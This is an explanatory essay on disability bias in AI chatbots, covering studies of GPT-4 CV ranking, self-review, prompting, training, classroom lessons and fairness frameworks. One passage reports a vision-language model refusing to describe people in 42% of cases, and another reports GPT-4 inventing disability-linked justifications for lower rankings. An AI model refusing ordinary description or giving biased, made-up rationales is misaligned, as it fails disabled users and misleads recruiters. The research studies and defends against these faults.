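For *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) took the CV of a team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and made six longer versions. Each version added four items that mentioned a disability: being a finalist for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a talk on a student panel and membership of a student organisation. GPT-4 then ranked each longer CV against the original for a real student-researcher job at a large US software company.

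The longer CV contained everything in the original plus four more achievements, but it ranked first in only 15 of 60 comparisons. In the team's checks, adding awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's ranking, so the added length doesn't explain the result.

| Disability named in the honours | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first by GPT-4 with instructions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
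| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total (of 60) | 15 | 37 |

GPT-4 also listed pros and cons for each candidate. It listed "less emphasis on leadership roles" as a con of the CV with the autism honours, although that CV had one more leadership award than the original. Another list included "personal challenges", which the depression CV never mentioned, as a possible distraction from technical work. A third described research on "AI for cerebral palsy", although the added items had nothing to do with research. GPT-4 used the word "commendable" 30 times, always about the longer CV and usually just before a criticism.

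GPT-4 wrote these lists after ranking the CVs, so they may be plausible justifications rather than the actual reasons for the ranking. They could still mislead a recruiter who reads them.

### What the instructions changed

Glazko and colleagues then made a custom version of GPT-4 using only written instructions. They asked it to show no ableist bias, commit to diversity, equity and inclusion, and follow the principles of disability justice, a framework from disabled activists. The final instructions were to act as an experienced hiring manager who understands disabled people's lives and avoids "making assumptions about users' abilities or experiences".

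The total rose from 15 first places to 37, but only the gains for deafness and for disability in general were statistically significant on their own. Blindness, cerebral palsy and autism each gained three first places, which could easily happen by chance in ten trials. Together, they rose from 7 to 16 out of 30. A rise that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the instructions probably helped at least some of them.

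The depression CV came first no more often with the instructions than without them. Ten trials are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Even if the instructions had doubled the CV's true rate of coming first from 20% to 40%, it would have come first in two or fewer of the ten trials about 17% of the time. Glazko and colleagues suspect that the heavy stigma around mental illness explains the result. They warn against judging a remedy by its average effect, and say they would be dismayed if readers concluded that their instructions had solved the problem.

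How much of the problem remains depends on what counts as a fair result. Jennifer Mankoff, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington (2024) that the longer CV should be ranked higher every time. By that standard, the model that had been given instructions still made 23 mistakes in 60 comparisons.

The study also doesn't distinguish fairness from favouritism. The CV with the disability honours was always the stronger one, so a model that preferred any disabled candidate would have scored perfectly. Including some comparisons in which the disabled candidate had the weaker CV would have distinguished the two. The same question arises in schools, where a chatbot told to support disabled students might judge their essays more accurately or just praise them more.

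### Having the model review its own answers

In self-review, the model answers first and then tries to correct its answer. In *Examining and Mitigating Ability-bias in LLMs via Self-Reflection*, Iyer, Jha and Pradhan (2025) tested this on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. They used questions from BBQ, a standard collection for measuring bias, about disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome, visual impairment and depression.

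Some of the questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them. An invented example is "A blind student and a sighted student worked on a project. Who needed more help?" The correct answer is "cannot be determined", and a model that picks the blind student has relied on a stereotype. Other questions include a sentence that makes the answer clear.

After GPT-3.5 had answered, the review had two steps:

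1. The model explained its reasoning and identified any bias or stereotype in its answer.
2. It rewrote the answer in the light of that review.

For the 140 questions with too little information, correct answers rose from 89 (64%) to 128 (91%), and answers containing stereotypes fell from 63 to one. More of the explanations also acknowledged the lack of information.

However, 11 rewritten answers were worse than the originals, and the model sometimes added facts that were not in the question. In a comment on an essay, an invented fact could do more harm than a patronising phrase. A teacher who uses self-review should therefore compare the two versions instead of assuming the second is better.

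The test also suits self-review unusually well. A model that became more likely to answer "cannot be determined" to every question would give more correct answers when there was too little information, even if it understood disability no better. On the 138 questions with enough information, only one original answer contained a stereotype, so there was almost nothing to correct. Schoolwork rarely allows such a response. For example, a chatbot can't answer "cannot be determined" when a student asks for comments on an essay.

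Later work suggests that self-review can help some groups more than others. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models judge descriptions of people and then review those judgments. The descriptions combined twelve traits, such as age, height and sexual orientation, but not disability. The models' internal associations with the word "person" were more or less pleasant depending on the description, and the review reduced this variation by 73% to 88% on average.

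The answers themselves improved less evenly. Llama 3 first labeled some of the people described as going against common expectations. When it reviewed these answers, it changed 86.5% of those about heterosexual people to neutral, but only 48.1% of those about gay people.

Zhang and colleagues report that bias grew for many other traits, but their measure probably exaggerates the increase. It divides the gap between two groups by the standard deviation across all the descriptions, and self-review also shrinks that standard deviation. In Llama 3.1, a gap would have to shrink by about 65% to keep the same score.

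### Why an instruction can miss a stereotype

An instruction is additional input that competes with the associations the model learned in training. "Don't be ableist" works only if the model connects the rule with the sentence it is about to write. That connection is easier to make for an insult than for "Involvement in mental health advocacy, while commendable, may not be relevant", which sounds like ordinary professional judgment. This may be why the instructions helped the deafness CV much more than the depression one, though nobody has tested this explanation.

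Models recognise some kinds of ableism better than others. *ABLEIST* (2025) tested how accurately a GPT-5 model could label ableism in hiring scenarios written by LLMs. In one setting, its accuracy was 92% for tokenism (including a disabled person for show) but only 65% for infantilisation (treating an adult like a child). A model that misses infantilisation is unlikely to remove it, whether it is following an instruction or reviewing its own work. A model that looks only for hostile words may also leave overly positive portrayals unchanged.

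More specific instructions may help. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 24 questions. Some were requests for help with planning or technical explanations, and others were about how to act more "normal". The models answered in three conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile of a user with autism, ADHD, dyslexia or both autism and ADHD, and with the profile plus four explicit rules. One rule prohibited advising users to "seem normal" or suppress their traits.

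Two models of the same kind as those being tested scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how strongly it encouraged users to hide their traits.

| Model | No profile | Profile only | Profile and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference, although it described the user's preferences in detail. Adding the rules cut the scores by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5, but the scores were already low, so the drop was only about a quarter of a point on the four-point scale. The test also measured almost exactly what one of the rules prohibited, so the result is good evidence that models follow a specific rule but weak evidence that they became less ableist in general. The two judging models' scores for infantilisation and stereotyping differed too much to be useful, and no neurodivergent people rated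 the answers.

In the grading test by Jadhav and colleagues, models gave lower marks to essays with language errors even though the prompt specifically told them not to penalise grammar, spelling or punctuation. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the link between correct language and good content lies too deep in the model for a prompt to override. That is plausible, but the marks may also have fallen because errors can make an argument harder to follow. The test does not show how much worse the bias would have been without the instruction.

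Prompts that list many kinds of diversity look even less promising. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) tested a request for 20 user profiles that were diverse in "abilities" as well as gender, age, ethnicity, social background and region. The request produced no statistically significant improvement in any kind of bias the study measured.

The wording of the question also affects bias. *DeFrame* (2026) found that bias on BBQ was on average twice as large for negatively framed questions as for positively framed ones. Existing remedies lowered the overall bias but did not necessarily close this gap. Special-education plans need to cover both what a student will struggle with and what the student can do, and a teacher who asks about the struggles may therefore get a more stereotyped answer than one who asks about the abilities, even with the same fairness instruction.

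A model can also avoid making unsupported guesses about people by declining to describe them. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* found that when prompts said the person in a picture might have a disability, GPT-4o made such guesses in fewer than 3% of its descriptions, but wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. These refusals would leave a blind student who relies on such descriptions no better off.

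### Training the model differently

Companies can also change the model by training it on better answers. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. One of them, individuation, has three steps: focusing on the individual instead of the group, gathering details about that person, and adjusting the first judgment to fit them.

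The team tried several ways of teaching these techniques to three open-weight models. One way was to train the models on 500 examples in which a biased statement is followed by a step-by-step correction, along with 100 ordinary examples. Disability was one of nine kinds of bias in the examples. In another, called guided revision, the model answered first and then applied the steps to its own answer.

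Training alone brought small and inconsistent improvements. Guided revision worked much better. On all three models, the two best methods tested were guided revision alone and guided revision combined with training. The models' scores on general reasoning tests held up. These results suggest that a set procedure for revising answers may help more than a small amount of extra training. However, the five bias tests mostly asked models to choose between sentences or answers, and none measured whether a student with a learning disability gets fewer comments on reasoning.

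Other results favour training. In the picture study, targeted prompts and training on preferred descriptions both reduced unsupported guesses about disabled people, but training produced larger and steadier improvements on two small models. The two studies trained models for different tasks and with different methods, so their results don't contradict each other.

Training can only correct biases that its examples cover, and disability is easy to leave out. *BiasGRPO* (2026) started with example questions about race, gender and religion, and used a language model to generate 303 more about disability. Some were direct questions about whether a claim about a disability was true, while others were neutral questions that might still draw a biased answer. This fills the gap with little effort, but a model that doesn't recognise infantilisation may not generate questions that reveal it, so disabled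 people should help write or check the examples.

### One request in three versions

Suppose a teacher wants comments on an essay by a 14-year-old girl with dyslexia who loses her place in long paragraphs but follows complex arguments well. The three prompts below are invented.

| Version | Prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "Comment on this essay. The student is 14 and has a learning disability." | Tested: a very similar prompt changed the feedback on 600 essays |
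| Diagnosis and fairness instruction | "Comment on this essay. The student is 14 and has a learning disability. Do not make ableist assumptions." | Partly tested: similar instructions gave uneven results for CVs, but essay feedback is untested |
| Needs only | "Comment on this essay by a 14-year-old. Keep each comment to two short sentences. Discuss the evidence and reasoning as thoroughly as you would for any student." | Reasoned proposal: untested in this form |

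The first prompt leaves out what "learning disability" means for this student, so the model has to guess. The second forbids some guesses but includes nothing to use in their place. In the third, the teacher has already used the diagnosis to choose a format and has specified what must stay the same.

Some indirect evidence supports the third version. Concrete facts about students reduced other kinds of bias in the school-counselling test, and at least one Texas teacher already gives the model a writing goal instead of a disability label. But Gupta and Buryi always combined the user's preferences with a diagnosis, so we can't tell from their study how well preferences work alone.

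Describing a student's needs can still reveal a disability. The chatbot left out the derivation of the Black-Scholes equation for the user who had asked for help with a screen reader but had not named a diagnosis. Asking for "short sentences" might similarly lead a model to expect a weak student. The last sentence of the third prompt is meant to prevent this, and it may matter more than leaving out the diagnosis. The approach also depends on the teacher knowing what the student needs.

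Researchers could test this by using the same 600 essays with four prompts that include the student's diagnosis, the student's needs, both, or neither. If the chatbot made as many comments on reasoning when given only the needs as when given neither, and fewer when the diagnosis was added, teachers would have good reason to leave the diagnosis out. If adding the diagnosis to the needs made no difference, teachers could include it when it is useful. The researchers should also test the fairness instruction on both strong and weak essays, to see whether it makes the comments more accurate or only kinder.

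### What individual users can't fix

A careful prompt helps only if the user controls what the model receives. Tan and colleagues point out that feedback tools may draw on student records in a school's learning management system, so the model may receive a diagnosis even if the user leaves it out of the prompt. The student's essay may also contain clues to a disability, which no wording of the prompt can remove.

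Users also can't easily tell whether a remedy has worked. Glazko and colleagues needed 120 rankings to find that their instructions helped the deafness CV but apparently not the depression one. A student who adds "please don't be ableist" sees only one answer, which will probably sound fair whether or not it leaves something out. Teaching people to notice bias helps them spot patronising sentences much more than it helps them spot omissions.

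The company that supplies the tool can see the whole prompt and run thousands of comparisons. It can write one specific rule that applies to every user, add a revision step before the answer appears, and publish results for each disability instead of an average. The revision step makes answers slower and more expensive, and the company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. Without that work, disabled students have to write better prompts than their classmates to get the same lesson.

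## Teaching students and teachers to recognise ableist output

Pupils are already reading what current chatbots write, whatever companies do about future models. Barron and colleagues argue that teachers and students both need the skills to resist discriminatory stories about marginalised groups. They end their analysis of forty ChatGPT stories with suggestions and resources for critical literacy lessons in schools. Critical literacy applied to chatbots is critical AI literacy, the ability to question what an AI system produces, including whose views it repeats and whom it leaves out.

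*Generative AI and the Unwritten Future of Critical Literacy* (2026), an essay for college teachers, describes activities in which students draw on their own lives to scrutinise chatbots. This is harder when the topic is disability, because a pupil who draws on her experience of dyslexia reveals it to the whole class. A lesson on ableist output therefore needs a source of experience other than the pupils' own disabilities.

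### A lesson with paired prompts

A paired-prompt test suits a classroom because it needs only a chatbot. A second-year computer science student at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran one alone and presented it at a conference in March 2026. According to UCLA's *Recap* (2026), the student asked chatbots for a short story about a person going through "a major personal life change", and then for the same story about a disabled person. The first prompt produced stories about events such as divorce or losing a job, while the second produced stories about pain and physical limits, treating the disability itself as the life change. When asked for a picture of someone with an invisible disability, image generators added a badge with those words on it. The student reports patterns and selected examples rather than counts, so the project is more useful as a model for a lesson than as evidence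 of how often this happens.

The following lesson is a proposal for pupils aged 13 and over. It takes two periods, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Ten pairs of pupils each ask a chatbot for an 80-word story about "a 15-year-old called Nadia who burns a cake", then about "a blind 15-year-old" and "a left-handed 15-year-old" who does the same. They use a school account with memory switched off and start a new chat each time. If the pupils are too young for an account, the teacher types the prompts.
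2. Each pair marks its three stories with a short checklist, and the class adds up the marks for each version.
3. The class compares the marked passages with writing by disabled authors.
4. Each pair rewrites one story and gives a reason for every change.

The stories about a left-handed Nadia show how much a story changes when the prompt mentions any trait. Pooling the results matters because a single pair of stories can easily mislead. Suppose the chatbot praises Nadia for being brave in 60% of the stories in which she is blind and 20% of those with no label. One pair would show that contrast only 48% of the time, no difference 44% of the time and the opposite difference 8% of the time. With ten pairs, more of the stories about a blind Nadia than of those with no label would praise her bravery about 96% of the time.

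A checklist should be short. For a course project at Colby College, *Do mainstream chatbots reinforce subtle disability stigma in everyday writing?*, Tariq tested four models with 50 everyday prompts and found several recurring patterns, including ordinary acts framed as inspiring, the word "despite", and disability taking over the story. The table adds a question about who makes the decisions and one about the disability evasiveness described by Barron and colleagues. All the sentences in the table are invented.

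| Question | Mark this | Leave this |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | "Her mother chose an easy recipe for her." | "Nadia asked her mother where the sugar was." |
| What earns praise? | "You're so brave for baking!" | "This icing is better than the bakery's." |
| What does "despite" imply? | "Despite her blindness, she loved food." | "Despite the smoke, she ate a slice." |
| Is there anything else in her life? | "All day she thought about the darkness." | "She was late for band practice." |
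| Do people pretend not to notice? | "Her friends never thought of her as blind." | "Omar told her where he had put the bowl." |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because without it pupils may conclude that any sentence about help, praise or blindness is ableist.

For the third step, the teacher could choose a passage from Nancy Mairs's memoir *Waist High in the World*, or shorter texts in which disabled people explain what is wrong with a sentence. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) published 276 such annotations in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*. They asked disabled people to identify the ableist words in a story, explain the problem and write a correction, and pupils can do the same. In one story, colleagues gather to admire an autistic programmer's approach. In the corrected version, they are happy that she solved the problem, and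 she offers to teach them how.

The class should read more than one author, because disabled people often disagree about particular sentences. When annotators from the same disability community judged the same story, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.18 to 0.40. A third of the participants in Smith and colleagues' second study saw ableism in a sentence that gave a blind woman "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her freshly brewed coffee filled the room. The lesson therefore can't have a complete answer key, and a pupil who leaves a sentence unmarked for a good reason has done the task well.

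The last step is to revise. Suppose the chatbot wrote this:

"Nadia had always dreamed of baking. Despite her blindness, she never gave up. Her mother measured the flour and switched on the oven for her. When the cake burned, Nadia wept, but her mother called her the bravest girl in the world."

Deleting the marked phrases would leave almost no story, so the pupils have to give Nadia something to do:

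"Nadia's screen reader announced a message from Omar, then eleven more. By the time she had answered them all, the kitchen was full of smoke. She cut off the black part, covered the rest with icing and told her family it was a new recipe."

Nadia is still blind in the second version, but the cake burns because she was chatting. Pupils may be tempted to remove the disability, which would also be a mistake. One participant in Smith and colleagues' study objected that an AI's corrections had removed a character's deafness and made the story less rich.

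Teachers can use the same lesson for their own training, but with the texts they generate at work, such as comments on an essay or goals for a special-education plan. These texts rarely contain words like "brave", and their worst fault may be an omission, so teachers should also list what each version covers. If the comments written without a disability label contain three requests for evidence and those written with a label contain only one, the list will show the difference even if every sentence in both versions is polite.

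### Keeping disclosure out of the lesson

Nearly 15% of US public-school students are in special education, so about 98% of randomly formed classes of 25 would include at least one of them. A teacher should therefore assume that some pupils in the room are disabled, including some whose disability nobody else knows about.

The simplest safeguard is to use only invented characters. The teacher writes the prompts and avoids any disability that the class would connect with a particular pupil. Nobody types in facts about themselves, their family or a classmate. The teacher also never asks a pupil to say how disabled people feel about a story, since the published authors provide that view. Pupils can mention their own experience if they want to, but the teacher shouldn't ask follow-up questions.

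Some pupils may not want to spend an hour reading demeaning stories about people like themselves, but asking for another task may reveal why. The teacher can avoid this by letting everyone choose, without giving a reason, between two sets of stories, one about a blind teenager and the other about, say, an 80-year-old man learning to swim. Nearly the same checklist works well for stereotypes about age.

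### Practising with an AI coach

The best experiment on learning to recognise ableism is *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), which studied 160 US adults, 12 of them disabled. Three groups of 40 chatted with a disabled character played by GPT-4o, in scenes set at a party or in an office. The fourth group read instead of chatting.

- With the biased coach, participants saw private suggestions before each turn that contained a subtle stereotype, such as asking Alex whether his disability made the party harder to enjoy.
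- With the inclusive coach, the suggestions were respectful, such as asking Alex whether he was enjoying the party.
- Without a coach, participants chose their own words.
- The reading group worked through seven pages about microaggressions, which are small and often unintended slights, and answered quiz questions.

Everyone rated 20 short scenes, half ableist and half fair, five days before this session, and 20 new scenes right after it. They used one seven-point scale to judge whether the disabled person would call the scene a standard social experience, and another to judge how that person would feel. The table shows the average changes. Improvement means lower ratings for ableist scenes and higher ratings for fair ones.

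| Group | Ableist scenes, standard | Ableist scenes, feelings | Fair scenes, standard | Fair scenes, feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coach | −0.75 | −0.74 | +0.11 | −0.07 |
| Inclusive coach | −0.21 | −0.28 | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| No coach | −0.18 | −0.24 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Reading | −0.29 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.20 |

Taheri and colleagues also calculated how much better people told the two kinds of scene apart:

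$$\Delta C = (F_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (F_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

where *F* is the average rating of fair scenes and *A* the average rating of ableist ones. On the "standard" scale, the gap grew by 0.85 points with the biased coach, 0.45 with the inclusive coach, 0.28 without a coach and 0.03 after reading. The gap before the session was about 1.8 points, so the biased coach increased it by nearly half.

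Bad advice taught people the most, and Taheri and colleagues think this is because people resisted it. To reject a suggestion, a person has to notice what is wrong with it and find something better to say. One participant called the coach's topics "rude and offensive" and ignored them, and another said the experience made them think about how they talk to disabled people.

Taheri and colleagues warn that the biased coach also made people more negative about fair scenes. The evidence is weak, because the drop of 0.07 is smaller than its standard error of 0.11. Most of the group's overall negativity came from lower ratings of ableist scenes, as intended. The problem is much clearer in the reading group, whose ratings of fair scenes fell on both scales.

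Reading still helped in some ways. It lowered the feelings rating of ableist scenes about twice as much as the inclusive coach did. On the same scale, readers improved at telling the scenes apart by 0.38 points, almost the same as the 0.39 for people who chatted without a coach, although the paper reports a significant difference between the two. Reading's main weakness was that it made people suspicious of everything, which is the best reason for including fair sentences in a lesson.

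The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the changes within each group, because the second set of scenes may have been easier or harder than the first. Of the 302 people who took the first test, 142 didn't return or had unusable data, which could have distorted the comparisons. The participants were adults who took the final test within minutes of the session.

A school shouldn't copy the biased coach without changes. Taheri and colleagues recommend that designers who use biased examples label them clearly, obtain consent, explain what is wrong and immediately offer a better alternative. Having pupils mark and rewrite a chatbot's story meets most of these conditions and still requires them to reject a bad sentence. We don't know whether this exercise has the same effect as the coach.

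### A page of explanation and automated feedback

Someone who recognises a stereotype may still decide to use it. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 103 US adults to imagine choosing pictures for a presentation about disabled people. Each participant rated ten images from the generator DALL-E 3, eight of which contained a stereotype. They then rated the images again with one of two aids, both or neither.

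The first of these aids was a page the researchers wrote, with example images, to explain four kinds of stereotype: pity, extraordinary or superhuman portrayals, a focus on medicine or death, and wrongly drawn assistive technology. They condensed these from a longer list that *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) compiled from focus groups with 25 disabled people. The second was feedback from GPT-4o-mini under each image on whether it contained any of the four.

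The page made people less willing to use the stereotyped images. Their average rating fell by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, from 3.8 to 3.2 for those who saw only the page. Two people who had given the top rating to a picture of a blind person wearing a blindfold changed it to the lowest. The AI feedback had no statistically significant effect on willingness to use the images. Neither aid significantly changed how well people thought the images represented disability.

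This is a smaller success than it may appear, because people rated the same pictures twice, could see their first answers, and had just read which faults to look for. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Taheri and colleagues ran a stricter test by using new scenes. In a lesson, pupils should likewise practise on the story about Nadia's cake and then mark a story about someone else.

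Many participants wanted people in the pictures to "look disabled", and some kept a sad or medical image for that reason. Epilepsy is hard to illustrate because a viewer can't see it. But a teacher who illustrates it with an unhappy patient stereotypes people with epilepsy, and a caption would work better.

People who read the page also became less confident in their judgments. Mack and colleagues suggest that these readers had realised how complicated the subject is. If so, lower confidence may be a good result, and a school that measures success by asking pupils how confident they feel could draw the wrong conclusion.

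The AI feedback was often wrong. It reported no stereotypes in 17 of the 40 images that contained at least one, or 43%. Mack and colleagues give this figure as 34% because they divide by all 50 images in the study. The feedback also reported stereotypes in two of the ten images that had none. When the feedback was wrong, people changed their ratings to match it about half the time.

In a second study, ten people made their own images with an image generator. One had worked as a manicurist and knew from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked for a picture of this, but none of her five attempts produced it, which made her doubt what she knew, and she concluded, "maybe it's not a thing". A pupil who knows less about blindness would be even easier to mislead.

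### Whether a chatbot can teach this itself

A chatbot could explain ableism to any pupil at any hour, and many disabled people like its explanations. Smith and colleagues had about 106 disabled people with some training in diversity or disability compare GPT-4o's annotations of ableist stories with a set based on disabled people's annotations. Participants agreed with both sets 72% of the time. Overall, 44% preferred GPT-4o's annotations, 23% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference.

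Participants liked the AI's plain language and consistent layout. They found the human annotations more emotionally resonant and closer to disabled people's lives, but also wordy, and sometimes the correction didn't fit the explanation. Some of these faults probably arose because the researchers combined many people's comments, using GPT-4o for a first draft and then editing it by hand. The study therefore compared one model with the combined comments of a group, rather than with a good teacher. While comparing the sets, participants also believed that both came from an AI, so the result doesn't show whether they would rather learn from a person.

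Another study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025), four models and 130 disabled people rated 200 social media comments for ableism on a ten-point scale. Forty other disabled people then assessed a sample of the models' explanations. On the 175 ableist comments, GPT-4 and Llama averaged 7.7 and 7.3, close to the disabled raters' 7.2. Gemini averaged lower, at 5.5, and Claude higher, at 8.2.

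The models' explanations were weaker, and one participant described them as "condemnation with no explanation". One comment claimed that a person with dyscalculia, which makes arithmetic difficult, would never succeed in science or technology. Participants found GPT-4's explanation, that this discourages the person and reinforces stereotypes, too generic to help. A disabled person pointed out that many people with dyscalculia do succeed in these fields, and that the commenter should have asked what support would reduce the barriers. Another comment said that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude's explanation was that this is a misunderstanding of disability, while a disabled person explained that many blind people have some sight. A pupil would learn a fact about blindness only from the disabled person's explanation.

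The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, partly because they asked the models for different things. Phutane and colleagues asked for a score and a reason, while Smith and colleagues asked for a detailed explanation and a correction. GPT-4's reasons in the first study averaged 12 words, compared with 35 for those written by disabled people. The participants who assessed explanations in that study also saw only the models' answers, so they never chose between a model's explanation and a person's. A chatbot may well teach better when asked for a detailed explanation than when asked to justify a score. All the models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may explain more.

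A more serious worry is that a model may teach pupils to look for forbidden words. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested how four small open-weight models classified 2,121 sentences about autism. The models often labelled a sentence ableist because it contained "aspie", an outdated and disputed term that some autistic people use for themselves. They also flagged sentences that quoted a slur to object to it. Yet they accepted sentences describing autism as a "deficit" or an illness, even when given examples of such language that people had labelled anti-autistic.

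The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and had to explain each decision in under five words, which left room for little more than a keyword. Large current models probably do better, but a GPT-5 model in the hiring scenarios also recognised some forms of ableism much less accurately than others. A pupil who learned to recognise ableism from Rizvi and colleagues' models would correct an autistic classmate's description of himself but miss the sentence that treats him as defective.

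Chatbots can still help teachers prepare. In *Evaluating the Use of ChatGPT in Preservice Special Education* (2026), 30 trainee teachers made handouts about disabilities, some with ChatGPT and the rest with traditional searches. The ChatGPT handouts were at least as accurate as the others. But the scoring only compared them with a textbook's definitions, characteristics and teaching strategies, so a handout could score well and still describe disabled students as a burden.

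In the lesson, the chatbot is most useful for writing flawed stories and giving a second reading of them. Pupils should mark a story before asking the chatbot to mark it, then look at where the two sets of marks differ. If they see the chatbot's answer first, many will probably adopt it, as the participants in the image study did. For disputed sentences, they should go back to what disabled authors have written, and accept that those authors may disagree too.

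### Who should do the work

Critics of such lessons can object that pupils didn't build the chatbot and shouldn't have to correct it. If ten million pupils each spend an hour learning to spot a stereotype, they spend ten million hours on a fault that a company could find with one set of tests. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, argue that private and technocratic interests make most decisions about generative AI, with little critical engagement from the communities it is supposed to serve. Teaching those communities to recognise ableist output doesn't give them more say in these decisions.

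Smith and colleagues note that expecting disabled people to keep correcting others' language is an unfair division of labour, even when they are paid. In an awareness lesson, a disabled pupil may end up doing this work unpaid and in front of classmates, for a product the school chose.

Companies can involve disabled people before pupils have to read a chatbot's output, instead of relying on students and teachers to recognise ableism in it. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (2026) describes a project in which researchers spent three months with three disability organisations in richer and poorer parts of the world. They developed a tool that helps communities define good representation. In a dissertation about generative AI and young adults with experience of special education, Tesoriero argues that the people whom researchers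 and decision-makers have usually excluded must help design how schools use the technology.

The supplier should fix the product, but that isn't a good reason to cancel the lesson. Pupils will meet the same stereotypes in films, old novels and conversation, where no company can remove them. Even a much better chatbot will sometimes write a patronising story, and a pupil who can see what is wrong with it is better off. The lesson becomes an excuse only if a school uses it to justify keeping a tool that treats disabled students badly. A school can help prevent this by sending the class's counts to the supplier and asking for a reply. The pupils then contribute evidence as well as learning to protect themselves, though the supplier should already have run a larger test.

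### Whether the effects last

No study discussed here shows that teaching pupils to recognise ableist AI output has lasting effects in real classrooms. Taheri and colleagues tested adults online, as did Mack and colleagues, and both teams measured the results in the same session. Barron and colleagues proposed lessons but didn't test them on pupils, and the UCLA student saw an audience react to side-by-side examples but didn't measure what anyone learned. Many of Smith and colleagues' participants said the annotations had taught them something, which is encouraging but self-reported. Research on other kinds of bias training, which Taheri and colleagues review, suggests that gains in awareness often fade without reinforcement.

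A school trial would be fairly simple. Half the classes would take the lesson in the autumn and the others in the spring, so that nobody misses it. Before the spring lessons begin, all the pupils would mark 20 new texts, ten ableist and ten fair, including some essay comments as well as stories. Several disabled readers would choose the texts and leave out any on which they disagreed. The score should count both kinds of mistake:

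$$J = \frac{\text{ableist texts marked}}{10} - \frac{\text{fair texts marked}}{10}$$

Suppose pupils without the lesson mark five ableist texts and one fair text as ableist, and score 0.4. Pupils with the lesson mark nine ableist texts and six fair ones, and score 0.3. A test with only ableist texts would show a large improvement, even though the pupils had become worse at telling ableist texts from fair descriptions of disabled people.

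## Ethical frameworks for fair treatment of disabled students

Deciding which texts count as ableist requires a view of what fair treatment is, and people who care about disabled students disagree about it. Four views recur in the debate: equal treatment, accommodation, disability justice and participation. An invented case shows how they differ. Owen, a first-year history student in Britain, has written an essay on the French revolution of 1848. One sentence runs to 70 words and loses track of its subject. More seriously, the essay concludes that rising bread prices caused the revolution, but its only evidence is that prices rose beforehand. Owen types, "I'm dyslexic. Can you comment on my essay?"

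### Equal treatment

On the simplest view, Owen should get the same comments he would have got if he had not mentioned dyslexia. Naraghi, Nierling and Wölfel, in *Enabling Dilemma of AI for Disabled Individuals*, cite a definition of fairness from machine learning research as the absence of "any prejudice or favoritism" based on people's characteristics. Favouritism includes undeserved praise, so the chatbot must point out the problem with bread prices as plainly to Owen as to anyone else. The chatbot's designer should run paired-prompt tests and remove the differences they reveal, and Owen's university should keep diagnoses out of the prompts it controls. A practical advantage of this view is that a company can check whether it has met the standard.

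The strongest objection is that identical comments may not be equally useful. If the chatbot writes six dense paragraphs, a classmate may read them in five minutes while Owen needs fifteen, because the designer chose a format that suits fluent readers. *What is the Point of Fairness?*, a paper on AI and disability, warns that relying on a single idea of fairness can reinforce existing power. A tool may benefit disabled people who are otherwise privileged while harming those who are unusual in several ways.

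A defender of equal treatment can reply that the rule forbids only differences based on the label, so Owen, like any student, can still ask for short comments. But many first-year students don't know what to ask for.

Naraghi and colleagues also refer to the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. The veil prevents people from choosing rules that favour themselves, but the rules they choose can still take dyslexia into account. Someone who might turn out to be Owen would hardly choose a rule that stops the chatbot from shortening its comments for him, so the veil probably doesn't favour identical answers for every student.

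### Accommodation and lowered expectations

Supporters of accommodation would let the chatbot's answer change as long as the goal of the assignment stays the same. If the goal is to argue from evidence, the chatbot may give Owen a short numbered list that text-to-speech software reads well, but the list must include the problem with bread prices. The designer should test format and substance separately, since only the format may vary with a disability. The university has to say what the essay assesses, because otherwise neither Owen nor the chatbot can identify which changes are acceptable.

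The same change can be an accommodation in one course and lowered expectations in another. Ignoring Owen's spelling is reasonable when the marks are for history, but not when they are for spelling. If the chatbot splits the 70-word sentence for him in a history course, he still has to do the historical reasoning. In a course on academic writing, the chatbot would have done part of the assignment.

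It is harder to decide how much feedback the chatbot should give. Suppose it finds ten faults, and each takes a classmate 12 minutes to correct and Owen 24. Correcting all ten would take the classmate two hours and Owen four. If the chatbot mentions only five, Owen also works for two hours but never learns about the others. It would be better to start with the five most important, tell him there are five more, and let him decide. Leaving out five without telling him lowers expectations, especially if those are the difficult ones. Owen may decide that he only wants to pass and ask for the two quickest improvements. He is entitled to make that choice, but the chatbot shouldn't use his dyslexia as a reason to make it for him.

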